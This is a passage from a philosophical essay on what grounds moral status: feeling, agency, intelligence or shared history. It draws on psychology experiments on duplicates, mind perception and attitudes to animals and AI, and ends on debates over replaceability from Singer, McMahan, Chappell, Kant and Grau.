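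The paperclip machine is harder to exclude, because it could make elaborate plans without a puppeteer. An agency theorist could accept that it has moral status but say that its project is worthless and that nobody has to help with it, just as nobody has to help a human make a billion paperclips. This is a fair reply to the objection about a universe full of paperclips, but a smaller case avoids it. Suppose the machine is alone on a lifeless planet, and a visiting astronaut takes its last spool of wire as a souvenir. She has thwarted its only aim, but if it feels nothing, it is hard to believe that she has wronged it.

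### Wanting with enthusiasm

A richer notion of desire might exclude the paperclip machine. Wanting to do something can mean being motivated to do it or finding the prospect appealing. Mogensen follows Wayne Sumner and Chris Heathwood in thinking that only the second kind of wanting matters for welfare. Someone who leaves the last slice of pizza out of politeness does what she is most motivated to do, but she still makes a small sacrifice because the pizza appeals to her.

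The argument then depends on what it means for something to appeal to an agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that it could mean reasoning normally from one's basic goals, as opposed to acting from habit or addiction. The paperclip machine meets that standard. Mogensen instead thinks appeal involves a positive emotion, or a disposition to have one. This excludes thermostats and corporations ("We do not feel sympathy for Samsung," he writes), and also the paperclip machine, unless its designers gave it emotions. He uses this view to explain Kagan's example of the robot mother who begs a scientist not to dissect her child. He thinks people react to her desperation and anger, not just to her goals.

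Mogensen argues that emotions can be unconscious, so this may not require feeling, even though it seems to. A driver trying to control a skidding car may realize how frightened she was only when the car stops and she sees her nails dug into the steering wheel. In experiments by Piotr Winkielman and Kent Berridge, people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The faces didn't change how people said they felt, but affected how much of a fruit drink thirsty people poured and drank.

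The participants might have had faint feelings they failed to report, and the driver may have felt her fear without thinking about it. Even if these emotions were unconscious, the people who had them also have conscious ones. Mogensen admits that the reactions to the drink were too weak to show whether unconscious emotions matter. He gives only modest credence to the view that a being could have welfare through unconscious emotions alone. He is much more confident that satisfying a desire benefits someone only if something like emotion is involved.

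If he is right, some animals might matter even if they aren't conscious. Flies, for example, move and hop more after repeatedly seeing something like an approaching predator, and take many seconds to calm down. The anti-anxiety drug diazepam makes them more willing to explore open spaces. Language models seem weaker candidates because, according to many theories, emotions involve sensing changes in one's own body, and these models have no bodies. But Mogensen wonders whether such theories apply only to biological minds.

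It remains unclear what an emotion without feeling is. If it is just an inner state that lasts for a while, responds to danger and changes behaviour, then engineers could easily give the paperclip machine something like fear of running out of wire. If it has to be much more like human fear, people may be relying on what fear feels like to decide what counts as an emotion.

Alternatively, a goal might matter if the agent judges it worthwhile. Chalmers thinks that desires based on such judgements matter about as much as those based on emotion. He is willing to allow that a zombie could have such desires too, but he doesn't have the intuition that they would give it moral status, so for him consciousness makes the difference. He also quotes a passage in which Kant seems to doubt that reason alone could motivate anyone. Kant said that without pleasure and displeasure, rational beings would understand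 objects "without being moved by them".

### What intelligence adds to a life that can be felt

Intelligence could still increase how well or badly life can go for a being that already matters because it can feel. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* says that, on many plausible theories, cognitive, emotional and social differences affect an animal's capacity for welfare. A person can spend ten years learning the cello or look forward to her daughter's wedding, and a squirrel presumably can't. She loses all of that if she dies, which would explain why killing her is worse than killing the squirrel, without assuming that her pain counts for more than an equally bad pain in a squirrel.

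Some mental abilities may be useful without raising the limit on how good a life can be. In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, McMahan (1996) observes that two people may be able to reach roughly the same high level of well-being even though their natural endowments make it easier for one of them. Skill at arithmetic may be one such ability. It helps someone get a good job, but a person who lacks it can have an equally happy marriage and friendships.

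Intelligence doesn't always make suffering worse. A woman waiting for biopsy results can suffer for weeks from thoughts that a dog would never have. But she can also understand that an injection will be over in a second, while the dog knows only that strangers are holding it down. Whether intelligence adds to suffering depends on the harm, so it would be a mistake to weight all of an animal's suffering by its intelligence.

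This view avoids the worst implications of grounding moral status in intelligence. A disabled child who can feel pain has moral status, and a chess program that feels nothing doesn't, however well it plays. But the view may still imply that a child with very limited mental capacities loses less by dying than other children do. Its defenders can say that killing her is still no more acceptable, if everyone with full moral status has an equal right to life. They then need some other reason why she has full status and a pig doesn't. They also face a version of the problem about cleverer beings. A creature with much richer experiences than ours might have the same moral status as we do but far more to lose, so a doctor who could save only one patient would have a reason to choose the creature over a human.

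## Do people's judgements follow history, feeling or intelligence?

Philosophers on every side of this debate appeal to intuitions, for example that a new Sistine Chapel wouldn't make up for the loss of the old one, that killing a Vulcan would be monstrous, or that a person matters more than a squirrel. Psychologists have tested similar judgements in children and thousands of adults. Their experiments can show how common an intuition is and what triggers it, and sometimes the trigger seems to have nothing to do with value.

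### The copying machine

Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom's *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008) tested whether young children share G. A. Cohen's attitude to his eraser. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, Hood and Bloom showed children aged three to six a conjurer's cabinet made to look like a scientific machine that could copy any object. Children were less likely to accept an identical replacement for something they were attached to than for a favourite toy.

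If the children had just distrusted the machine or disliked giving up their property, they should have refused copies of their toys just as often. So attachment made a difference. But a child who suspects that the machine isn't perfect has more to lose when the object is a beloved blanket, and may refuse out of caution.

The other study in the paper largely avoids this problem, because the children had no attachment to the objects. Many of them valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an exact copy of it, but they didn't favour the original of another kind of valuable object. If they had preferred originals only because originals were worth money, they should have done so for both objects. The most likely explanation is the link with the Queen. We can't tell from the study's design whether the children thought that something of her had passed into the object, or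 just thought it mattered that the object was hers.

A later experiment raises a doubt about thought experiments that involve duplicates. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom showed five- and six-year-olds a machine that appeared to duplicate a live hamster. An article in Scientific American reports that most children expected the new hamster to have the same physical traits, such as a broken tooth, but about half thought it wouldn't share the original's memories. When the hamster had a name, Dax, about 70 per cent doubted that its mental traits had been copied. McGinn and Kahane ask readers to imagine people who are exactly alike. If adults keep some of the children's doubt, a reader who feels that a duplicate couldn't take someone's place may not be imagining an exact duplicate.

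### Credit, contact and price

Adults prefer originals too. In *Art and authenticity* (2012), the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom compared two explanations. People may value an original as the result of a unique creative act, which they called performance, or because the artist was in physical contact with it, which they called contagion. In five experiments, participants read about an original painting or piece of furniture that somebody had duplicated. The scenarios also differed in how the original and the duplicate came to exist.

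Such variations are necessary because an ordinary original is both the artist's achievement and something the artist has touched. An artist who designs a sculpture and leaves the casting to a foundry deserves credit for it but may never have touched it. The artist's old coat has been touched often but isn't an achievement. Comparing paintings with furniture also tests whether people simply prefer whatever came first. The Psychologist, a magazine that summarised the research, reports that both explanations seem to be right, since people value the originality of the performance and also think a work has a special quality because it came from the artist's own hand.

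Newman and Bloom also mention scarcity, since there is only one original. *The Vanity of Small Differences* questions whether scarcity explains the ordinary preference for originals over copies, because an original also has a link to the artist that copies lack. Bradford found the same confusion in the case of the last Stradivarius. *Study finds 'magical contagion' spreads creator's essence to pieces, adding value* (2014) describes further research by Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith, in which people distinguished between an exact replica by the original artist and one by somebody else. Both are replicas, so the difference can't come from one of them being the first of its kind.

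Adults know that originals sell for more, so when they judge how valuable a painting is, they may partly be guessing its price. Price is less likely to explain Hood and Bloom's results, because few four-year-olds know about such price differences.

### Experience and agency

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) is the best-known study of how people think about minds. In its survey, 2,040 people completed 2,399 questionnaires, comparing 13 characters in pairs. The characters included a baby, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a frog, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each questionnaire covered either one of 18 mental capacities, such as the ability to feel pain, or one of six personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more.

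Gray and colleagues found that the answers about capacities varied along two main dimensions. The first, which they called Experience, included eleven capacities, such as hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, and accounted for 88 per cent of the variation. The second, Agency, included seven, such as self-control, planning, memory and thought, and accounted for 8 per cent. Respondents thought God had a great deal of Agency but little Experience.

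Respondents said they would find it more painful to harm characters that seemed to have more Experience (a correlation of 0.85, against 0.26 for Agency). Judgements about whether a character deserved punishment for causing a death were more closely related to Agency (0.82, against 0.22 for Experience). This seems to support Bentham's view, since people's reluctance to harm a being follows what they think it can feel.

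But these correlations are across only 13 characters, so one or two unusual characters could change them a lot. The question about harm also asked what the respondent would find painful, and people can find it painful to do things that wrong nobody, such as smashing a grandmother's teapot. When Gray and colleagues asked which characters people would want to save from destruction, the answers correlated with both dimensions.

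*The Two Sources of Moral Standing* (Sytsma and Machery, 2012) argues from a series of experiments that ordinary people use two independent cues to moral standing: Experience and Agency, meaning the complexity of a being's thinking and way of life. The paper suggests that this explains why philosophers have divided into two traditions, one emphasising pain and pleasure and the other complex minds. If this is right, neither tradition can claim to have common sense on its side, because each emphasises only one of the two cues that ordinary people use.

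Feeling may matter more than intelligence in these judgements. *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* surveyed 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, the moral standing people gave an entity was most strongly related to how sentient they thought it was, so the pattern is unlikely to be just Western. But this is another correlation, and the influence could run the other way, because people who already care about an animal may be more willing to believe it has feelings. To find out what changes people's judgements, researchers need experiments that vary what participants are told.

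### Clever aliens and clever pigs

In *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) told 59 Americans about an imaginary alien species called trablans. Half read that trablans were inquisitive and used tools, and half read that they often failed to learn even simple rules. In the story, a scientist then suggested eating them. Of those who read about clever trablans, 93.5 per cent voted against hunting them, compared with 60.7 per cent of the others. The two groups' ratings of the trablans' moral standing differed by 0.84 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual conventions.

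Piazza and Loughnan suspected that people would ignore the same information about an animal they ate. In their next study, 143 British pork eaters read that pigs, tapirs or trablans were either quite clever or not clever compared with dogs. Being described as clever raised the moral standing of trablans by 1.06 standard deviations and that of tapirs by 0.71, but that of pigs by only 0.38, which was not statistically significant. They concluded that intelligence didn't matter for pigs. That conclusion is too strong, because the effects for the three animals didn't differ significantly (p = 0.319), and an effect of 0.38 in a small group may well be real.

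Their last study gives better evidence. Some of its 117 participants rated pigs for themselves on a scale from 0 to 100, while others predicted how a bacon lover called John would rate them. Learning that pigs were cleverer than dogs, rather than the reverse, raised participants' own ratings from about 33 to 43 and the predictions for John from about 29 to 60. This time the difference between the two effects was significant, and it appeared again in a combined sample of 168 people. People apparently expect a fact to change someone else's mind about eating pigs much more than it changes their own.

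The results for trablans may be weaker evidence for intelligence as a ground of moral status than they seem, because someone who reads that a creature is inquisitive may also imagine that it has a richer emotional life. Piazza and Loughnan themselves note that people's beliefs about an animal's intelligence and its capacity to suffer are highly correlated, so describing one can change beliefs about both.

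People give weight to mental capacities, but species membership matters to them as well. In Caviola, Wilks and colleagues' *Becoming Speciesist* (2025), children and adults in the United States and Spain faced dilemmas about humans and monkeys with different cognitive capacities. They tended to favour the individuals with higher capacities whatever their species, though children did so less consistently. Yet *Humans first* (Caviola et al., 2022) found in six studies that most people put humans before animals even when the animals had equal or greater mental capacities, so capacities don't explain all of the priority people give to humans.

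### An assistant called Corion

To separate the effects of autonomy and sentience, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) described an imaginary digital assistant, Corion, with both, neither, or only one of them. Corion could do calculations and solve problems in every version, so the study varied autonomy rather than intelligence. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals. The sentient Corion had sensations and moods, and felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze came into the room.

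The first two of the paper's four experiments, which each described only one feature, show why this design is needed. In one, 254 people thought Corion was much more sentient when they read that it was autonomous, and in the other, 256 people thought it was much more autonomous when they read that it was sentient. This spillover was small in the last two experiments, which had 741 and 1,451 participants and specified both features for everyone.

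In the larger of these experiments, both features increased agreement with statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect". Each accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in answers that the other didn't explain. In the smaller one, the figures were about 4 per cent for sentience and 1 per cent for autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience has a stronger influence overall, with an average effect of 0.90 standard deviations across the four experiments, compared with 0.70 for autonomy. However, these averages combine moral concern with how much of a mind people thought Corion had and how threatening they found AI. The advantage of sentience is less clear for moral concern alone, and autonomy had a slightly larger effect on concern in the experiments that described only one feature.

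In the largest experiment, people showed the least moral concern when Corion had neither feeling nor self-direction, but giving it both didn't reliably raise concern above the level that either produced alone. People seem to treat the two as alternative reasons for concern, much as Sytsma and Machery would predict. But the moral questions were about robots and AIs in general, so participants never said whether anyone could wrong Corion itself.

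*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) also found mixed judgements, this time about AI systems that people already know. Participants rated 14 of these systems and 12 other entities. They rated the AI systems low on capacity for experience and low to moderate on agency, but higher on the ability to act morally and to be treated rightly or wrongly. This may mean that people don't think moral status requires much of a mind, or it may be a loose way of talking. As Theriault and Young (2014) point out, people can treat a clock or a car as having "a mind of its own" while knowing that it might need something like a brain to really have one.

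### Whom to save from a fire

Mazor, Risoli and colleagues, in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, measured how much particular signs of a mind matter to people. In three experiments, 652 adults read about pairs of alien species that differed in one or two respects, and chose which of two groups to save from a fire. One group always consisted of ten aliens with a certain trait. If a participant saved them, the next participant faced the same choice with one more alien in the other group, and if not, with one fewer. Over many participants, that group's size settles around the point where people value the two groups equally.

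The table gives the results of the second experiment, which had 212 participants.

| Trait of the ten aliens | Number of aliens without it that people valued equally |
|---|---|
| Can tell very similar shades of red apart | 16.2 |
| Can learn to link a light with a treat that comes a second later | 14.6 |
| Recognise themselves in a mirror | 12.6 |
| Have DNA made from the same components as human DNA | 12.2 |
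| Have eyes side by side, not one above the other | 11.1 |
| Have red blood, not yellow | 10.9 |
| Have two hand-like limbs, not five | 10.1 |
| Hide when caught stealing | 9.7 |

A third experiment with 390 people found a similar pattern, and every trait except the last two had a significant effect. Recognising oneself in a mirror raised ratings of consciousness more than any other trait, but people gave fine colour vision more weight than mirror recognition when they decided whom to save. Mazor and colleagues think this fits Bentham and Mill better than Kant, who linked moral worth to self-awareness.

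The support for Bentham is weaker than it looks, because telling shades of red apart is neither pleasant nor painful. Linking a light with a later treat also takes learning and memory, so these signs of consciousness could equally be signs of intelligence. In a small first experiment, more sophisticated good and bad feelings seemed to count for less than better vision. But both species had good and bad moods, so the comparison didn't test whether having feelings matters at all.

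### Debunking the love of originals

A debunking argument is an explanation of why people would hold a belief whether or not it was true. If the explanation works, the fact that people hold the belief is no evidence for it. For the belief that originals have special value, the explanation is that people half-believe in a kind of magic. Boston Review gives the example of the last polystyrene cup that Elvis Presley drank from, which seems irreplaceable although any similar cup would hold a drink just as well. If admirers treasure it because they feel that it contains something of Elvis, they are mistaken about the cup, and they would feel the same even if it had no final value.

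The legal scholar Amy Adler (2023) argues instead that the art market's insistence on authenticity is a convention, often arbitrary and ultimately a fiction everyone has agreed on. The market for NFTs, digital tokens linked to files that anyone can copy, now depends on the same fiction.

No single explanation covers every case. The art market may determine which paintings people admire, but it can't explain why a small child wants her own blanket back. Contagion from an admired person might explain the appeal of the Queen's possessions, but it hardly explains the appeal of Cohen's eraser, since the history he wanted to keep was his own. Newman and Bloom's other explanation, credit for a performance, doesn't involve magical thinking, because Michelangelo did paint the ceiling and someone who copies it hasn't achieved the same thing. *The Vanity of Small Differences* adds that even if contagion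 effects come from magical thinking, it isn't clear that they are irrational influences that lead people to misjudge art.

The debunking argument works best against someone whose only evidence is that originals feel special. Matthes instead relies on a fact about Jefferson's desk, arguing that it connects people with the past because it was there. The Creativity Post's *The Value of Authenticity and Irreplaceability* sensibly concludes that learning an object is authentic should start our thinking about its value rather than end it.

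### Debunking intuitions about feeling

In Mazor and colleagues' study, people who saved the red-blooded aliens also tended to rate them as more conscious than the yellow-blooded ones. This suggests that intuitions about which beings are sentient respond to a cue that seems irrelevant, since blood colour is a poor guide to whether a creature can feel. DNA is less clearly irrelevant, because human biology is the only kind that any of us knows from experience to produce feelings. The researchers also tested whether beliefs about consciousness explain why people save biologically similar aliens, and found no evidence that they do. Some participants may just prefer creatures like themselves.

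This is a good reason to distrust snap judgements about octopuses or robots, but not to doubt that feeling matters. Someone can be bad at recognising pain and still be right that pain is bad. Similarly, Piazza and Loughnan's findings cast doubt on pork eaters' low opinion of pigs, but they don't show whether a pig's intelligence should count.

Experiments alone can't establish which cues are irrelevant to moral standing. In *Cruel nature*, Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014) found in four studies that people give less moral standing to animals they see as harmful, and that this effect is independent of how much the animals seem able to feel or think. A sentientist will call this a bias, because a shark that bites swimmers can suffer as much as one that doesn't. Someone who believes that a being can forfeit part of its moral status will disagree, even if both accept all the data, because the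 question is a moral one.

A debunking argument against sentientism would need to explain why people think feelings matter, not just how they detect them. Kammerer's criticism of introspection is one attempt, and another starts from evolution. Ancestors who were distressed by a baby's cries raised more children, so people would probably care about suffering whether or not it really mattered. But evolution could equally explain why people respect others' goals, since those who ignored what their allies and rivals wanted would have done badly. It could also explain why people cling to familiar things. If this kind of argument works, it weakens the intuitions behind all the proposed grounds and gives no reason to prefer intelligence or history to feeling.

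## If beings matter for a feature they share, why is none replaceable?

Someone who says that a woman matters because she can feel, or because she can run her own life, has given a reason that applies just as well to the woman next door. But if the first woman died, the arrival of another who could feel and plan equally well would not put things right. Most people would accept each of the following claims, but they can't all be true:

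1. Each person matters because of some feature, such as the capacity to feel.
2. Other people have this feature to the same degree.
3. If something matters because of a feature, then anything else that has the feature to the same degree can make good its loss.
4. No other person can make good the loss of a person.

Making good a loss, in this sense, means cancelling it, so that nothing remains to regret. Kreft (2022), in *Irreplaceability and the Desire-Account of Love*, gives the example of a lost book. A new copy usually cancels the loss completely, and it would be odd to keep grieving for the old one. If the old copy had notes in its margins, a new one cancels only part of the loss. Kreft thinks that when parents lose a child, nothing can cancel even part of the loss. Adopting another child may make their grief easier to live with, but nobody expects the grief to shrink in proportion to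 how closely the second child resembles the first.

The first three claims imply that the fourth is false, so at least one of the four must be false. Someone could reject claim 2 and say that people matter because each is unlike the others, but then people with exact duplicates would matter less. Rejecting claim 1 leaves only the fact that she is this particular woman, which doesn't identify anything about her that could matter. Peter Singer rejects claim 4 for some beings. Most of his critics want to keep it, so they need to explain what is wrong with claim 3.

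### Thirty years for thirty-one

In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen argued that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, because without that demand there would be no pigs. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument. It assumes that killing an animal is acceptable if we replace it with another that will have an equally pleasant life and would not otherwise have existed.

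The same reasoning seems to apply to people. Suppose a woman has 30 good years ahead of her. Someone kills her painlessly in her sleep and creates a new person who will have 31 years that are just as good. The killing causes no grief or fear and has no other effect on anybody else. On what Singer calls the total view, we should produce as much happiness as possible, even by creating new beings. The killing loses 30 good years and the creation adds 31, so on this view the world is better by one good year. On the prior-existence view, we should consider only those who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. The new person doesn't count, so 30 good years are lost.

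Singer says that utilitarians who accept the total view must regard sentient beings as valuable only because they make valuable experiences possible. He compares them to containers, where breaking one doesn't matter as long as its contents can be moved to another without spilling. He warns against taking the metaphor too seriously, because pleasure, unlike wine in a bottle, can't exist apart from someone who feels it.

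The argument doesn't justify factory farming, since the animals' lives there seem to be more of a burden than a benefit to them. But it does justify practices that few meat eaters would accept. Singer imagines parents who have their newborn child cloned so that the child will have a source of organs later in life. Scientists modify the clones so that their minds never develop beyond those of infants, and the clones live happily until surgeons painlessly kill them. The money from the organs pays for the next generation of clones. By Leslie Stephen's reasoning, nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for organs than the clones, since they wouldn't exist without it.

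The prior-existence view avoids all this, but it has other difficulties. Derek Parfit compared two women. The first is pregnant, and her child will have a significant disability unless she takes a harmless pill. The second isn't pregnant yet, and if she conceives now rather than waiting three months, her child will have the same disability but still have a life well worth living. The first woman's child could complain that her mother should have taken the pill, but the second woman's child can't complain that her mother should have waited, because her mother would then have had a different child. Parfit and Singer think the second woman would act just as wrongly as the first. The prior-existence view can't explain this, since her choice makes nobody worse off. It also gives no reason, apart from the effects on others, not to create someone whose life would be nothing but misery. Singer concludes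 that the interests of possible people must count, and takes this to be a step towards accepting replaceability.

McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that replacing someone differs from the choice facing a woman who will have one child whatever she does, because replacing someone means creating a person when we could have created nobody. McMahan compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating a new person who will live to 60. Either choice gives somebody 60 years of life, but it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons for both. So possible people can count for something without counting as much as people who are already alive.

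### The wish to go on living

Singer thinks only some beings are replaceable. According to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009), he once suggested applying the total view to beings that aren't self-conscious and the prior-existence view to those that are, but later dropped the idea and appealed to preferences instead. A woman who sees herself as having a future can want to live to see it, and killing her frustrates that desire. An animal that lives entirely in the present has no such desire. Singer says that, from its point of view, dying and being replaced is no different from falling asleep and waking up with no memory of having existed. He adds that the animal's pains and pleasures still count, even though it has no interest in going on living.

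Many animals may not live like this. A reply published with Singer's essay points out that a cow walking towards better grass wants to reach it and has to stay alive to do so. Killing her on the way frustrates that desire even if she has no idea of death.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a more general problem. If other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, why can't new preferences, created to replace that desire, do the same? Singer replied that an unsatisfied preference is like a debit in a ledger, and satisfying it only cancels the debit. People don't make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. On this view, creating a person with many desires and satisfying them all produces no net gain, so it can't make up for frustrating the desires of someone who already exists.

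But everybody dies with some desires unsatisfied. If every desire begins as a debit, even the happiest life ends slightly in debt, and it would have been better if nobody had been born. Singer avoids this conclusion by adding a second kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences. Happiness, and perhaps love and knowledge, can make a life good even if nobody wanted that life beforehand.

McMahan argues that this addition brings the problem back. If the good things in a new life can outweigh the new person's own frustrated desires, they can presumably also outweigh the frustrated desire of the woman who died to make room for her. If no amount of good things can outweigh a frustrated desire, it is wrong to create anybody.

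McMahan holds that the strength of a being's interest in its future depends on how good that future would be and how closely memories, plans and character connect the being to its future self. He also thinks we have a stronger reason to protect an existing being's interest in a benefit than to create a new being who would have the same benefit. He gives no figures, but for illustration we could multiply the good years ahead by the strength of the connection, say 0.9 for an adult and 0.1 for a newborn, and then by ten because the being already exists.

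| Who would die | Weight of the reason not to kill | New people with 31 good years each needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| An adult with 30 good years ahead | 30 × 0.9 × 10 = 270 | 9 |
| A newborn with 30 good years ahead | 30 × 0.1 × 10 = 30 | 1 |

McMahan accepts that some newborns are replaceable, particularly when a congenital condition would make a child's life unusually short or poor and it isn't feasible for both that child and a replacement to live. Many people find this appalling, and their convictions about disabled children count against his theory as they count against Kant's. An adult has much more protection, but some number of new people would still outweigh the reason not to kill her. McMahan thinks every form of utilitarianism has this result except the prior-existence view, which he rejects. He therefore adds a constraint against killing people who have done nothing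 to make themselves liable to it, even when killing them would have better results. He allows that the constraint might give way in extreme conditions, but he thinks replacing a person is never permissible in practice.

A constraint on killing explains what people may not do to the woman, but not why she is irreplaceable. If lightning kills her and nine happy people then come into existence, nobody has broken the constraint, but the nine don't make up for her loss.

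### A separate good for each person

Critics of utilitarianism often say that it treats people as mere containers of value. Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, distinguishes two versions of this charge. One is that utilitarians care about happiness rather than about the people who are happy. Suppose Bob is in agony, and a utilitarian whose only aim is to reduce pain in the universe helps him. To her, the benefit to Bob is just a side effect. If she came to believe that his pain was good for him, she would still want to get rid of it. Chappell agrees that this attitude is perverse, but says utilitarians don't have to share it, because they can hold that pain is bad because it is bad for the person who feels it.

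The other version is that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. Chappell imagines Connie, who has enough antidote to save one of two poison victims. Both plead with her, but saving either would produce the same total welfare. She therefore feels indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks she is making a deep moral mistake. Banknotes are interchangeable because people want them only for what they can buy. Connie likewise treats each victim's welfare only as a means to increasing the total.

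According to Chappell, utilitarians can avoid treating people as replaceable by holding that each person's welfare is valuable for its own sake, separately from everyone else's. Someone who understood this would be torn over which of two victims to save, as she might be torn between saving a great painting and an equally great sculpture. By contrast, nobody is torn between a left-foot massage and an equally pleasant right-foot one. Someone who invests $5 and gets back $10 has nothing to regret. But if helping one person greatly does a smaller harm to another, that harm is still regrettable for the sake of the person who suffers it.

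Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, reports Seth Lazar's objection that total welfare just is everyone's welfare taken together, so nobody could value the total for its own sake while valuing each person's welfare only as a means. But the example of foot massages suggests that somebody could. We can want more pleasure without caring which foot it comes from, so wanting a total isn't the same as wanting each of its parts for its own sake.

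If Chappell is right, claim 3 is false. Two people's welfare can be valuable for the same reason and to the same degree and still be two separate goods, so a gain in one can outweigh a loss in the other without cancelling it. The new person's 31 years may be a greater good than the dead woman's 30, but there is still something to regret for her sake.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a utilitarian who regrets the woman's death might still have to kill her. Chappell suggests that death is bad partly because it cuts short people's plans and projects, and that this could outweigh the small gain from a slightly happier replacement. It might not outweigh the gain from a hundred replacements. Chappell would say that this is a complaint about which acts utilitarianism permits, not about its attitude towards people. That distinction is fair, but part of what people mean by calling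 someone irreplaceable is that nobody may kill her to make room for somebody else, even with regret.

Chappell's reply also works less well for people who don't exist yet, because there is no particular person whose welfare we could want for her own sake. He suggests that we could still have separate desires for Bill to have a happy child and for Max to have one, perhaps "for the sake of the world". But he allows that it may be right not to care whether the hundredth child born in 2500 is a boy or a girl. If so, he says, distant future people are interchangeable on any moral theory, and the important thing is that we don't treat actual people as interchangeable too.

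This seems right, and it means the woman differs from her replacement in that she is already a particular person, while any equally happy person would do in place of a replacement who doesn't exist yet. Chappell leaves open whether this is a reason to help existing people rather than create happier ones.

### Separate lives and dignity

John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that "utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." A person can sensibly have a painful operation now to be healthier later, because the same person benefits. Rawls thought that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if a benefit to one person could make up for another's pain. Bradford mentions a similar view about pleasure, on which one pleasure can replace another only within the same person's life.

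As Rawls's point explains, a gain to someone else doesn't compensate a person for her loss, because she gets nothing back. This is true whether or not anybody loves her, so it could give everyone a reason to regret her loss. But it doesn't rule out trade-offs, since a hospital with one bed still has to choose between two patients. In *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell even argues that respecting the separateness of persons requires adding up their losses. He says that torturing five people to death is five times as bad as torturing one to death, all else equal. Anyone who thinks that separateness forbids sacrificing one person to save five needs a further premise about rights.

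In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but something with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Kant thought that all rational beings have dignity, so none of them is replaceable.

This may seem to restate the puzzle, because if all rational beings have dignity for the same reason, each seems to be equivalent to any other. A Kantian could reply that dignity is a claim to respect, not an amount of value that one person could lose and another restore. On this view, respecting one person can't make up for failing to respect another, just as a judge who gives one defendant two fair trials has not made up for denying another defendant a trial. The example also gives a reason to reject claim 3, since the two defendants have equal claims for the same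 reason, but neither can receive what the judge owes to the other.

This argument doesn't depend on rationality. A vet who treats one injured dog twice hasn't made up for leaving another untreated. So someone could accept Kant's contrast between price and dignity without accepting that only rational beings have dignity.

The philosopher Christopher Gowans at first gave a more direct answer. In a 1994 book, according to Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, he argued that each person has a different intrinsic value. If people's values differ because their features do, he was rejecting claim 2. But on Moore's view, an exact duplicate of a person would have the same intrinsic value as she does, and most people wouldn't accept the duplicate in her place. By 1996 Gowans had given up his earlier view and explained irreplaceability by people's capacities as free and responsible agents. Grau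 thinks this explanation is incomplete, because a baby isn't responsible for anything yet, but its mother wouldn't accept another baby instead.

### Why love doesn't transfer to a duplicate

Grau asks readers to imagine that a close friend is moving to a planet exactly like ours, where she will live the life she would have lived here, and that an exact duplicate will take her place on Earth. Nobody need be worse off in any ordinary way, since the friend will presumably do just as well there and the duplicate is just as good company. Most people would still find the swap disturbing. Grau adds that if you were the one leaving and your friend didn't mind getting a duplicate, you would suspect that she had never really loved you.

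It isn't obvious that this reaction makes sense, because people seem to love their friends for their qualities. The seventeenth-century philosopher Pascal pointed out that a man who loves a woman for her beauty will stop loving her if smallpox destroys it. He concluded that we never love a person, only qualities. It seemed absurd to him that we could love a person's soul whatever its qualities.

Grau replies that these aren't the only options. He follows Saul Kripke, who observed that a brown wooden table is a table that has those qualities, not a bundle of them or a mysterious thing hidden behind them. In the same way, we can love a particular person who is witty and kind, rather than loving wit and kindness wherever they occur.

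What people love is not mysterious, then, but we still need a reason to prefer the friend to a duplicate with all the same qualities. Grau finds that reason in the history two people share, especially what they have done together. No one else can have that history, and a duplicate created this morning has done nothing with you. On this account, the friend has final value because of her relationship to you, much as a relic can have final value because of its past.

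Grau applies this to a $2.3 million research project in Texas that aimed to clone a dog called Missy. He thinks her wealthy owners weren't sentimental enough, although critics said they were too sentimental. If they could transfer their love to a clone, they may have loved Missy's shiny coat and playfulness rather than Missy herself.

Niko Kolodny also appeals to relationships. On his view, a father's reason for loving his daughter is that she is his daughter, and he doesn't have this relationship with her duplicate. *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love* (2025), which builds on Kolodny's work, argues that other theories can't explain both why love lasts and why it is selective. If the daughter's qualities justified her father's love, it should fade when they changed. If her being a person were enough, he would have the same reason to love everyone.

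Neither Grau's account nor Kolodny's explains why strangers should think that a person is irreplaceable. A man whose friends and family have all died has no one left who shares a past with him, but it would be no more acceptable to replace him than to replace anyone else. The points made by Rawls, Chappell and Kant do apply to him, but they don't explain why his wife, if she were alive, should care more about his death than about a stranger's.

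Kreft describes a case that involves both kinds of reason. The parents of a small child, Ada, can exchange her for Eva, who has every quality they love in Ada and also sleeps better. Ada would flourish in her new family and is too young to notice the change. If her parents love her, they will refuse. Kreft thinks that if they accepted in a moment of confusion, they would later feel guilt as well as grief, even though Ada had come to no harm. They would feel that they had wronged her by treating her as replaceable. Many people with no special love for Ada would also agree that her death would be an irreplaceable loss to the world, but it wouldn't injure them as it would injure her parents.

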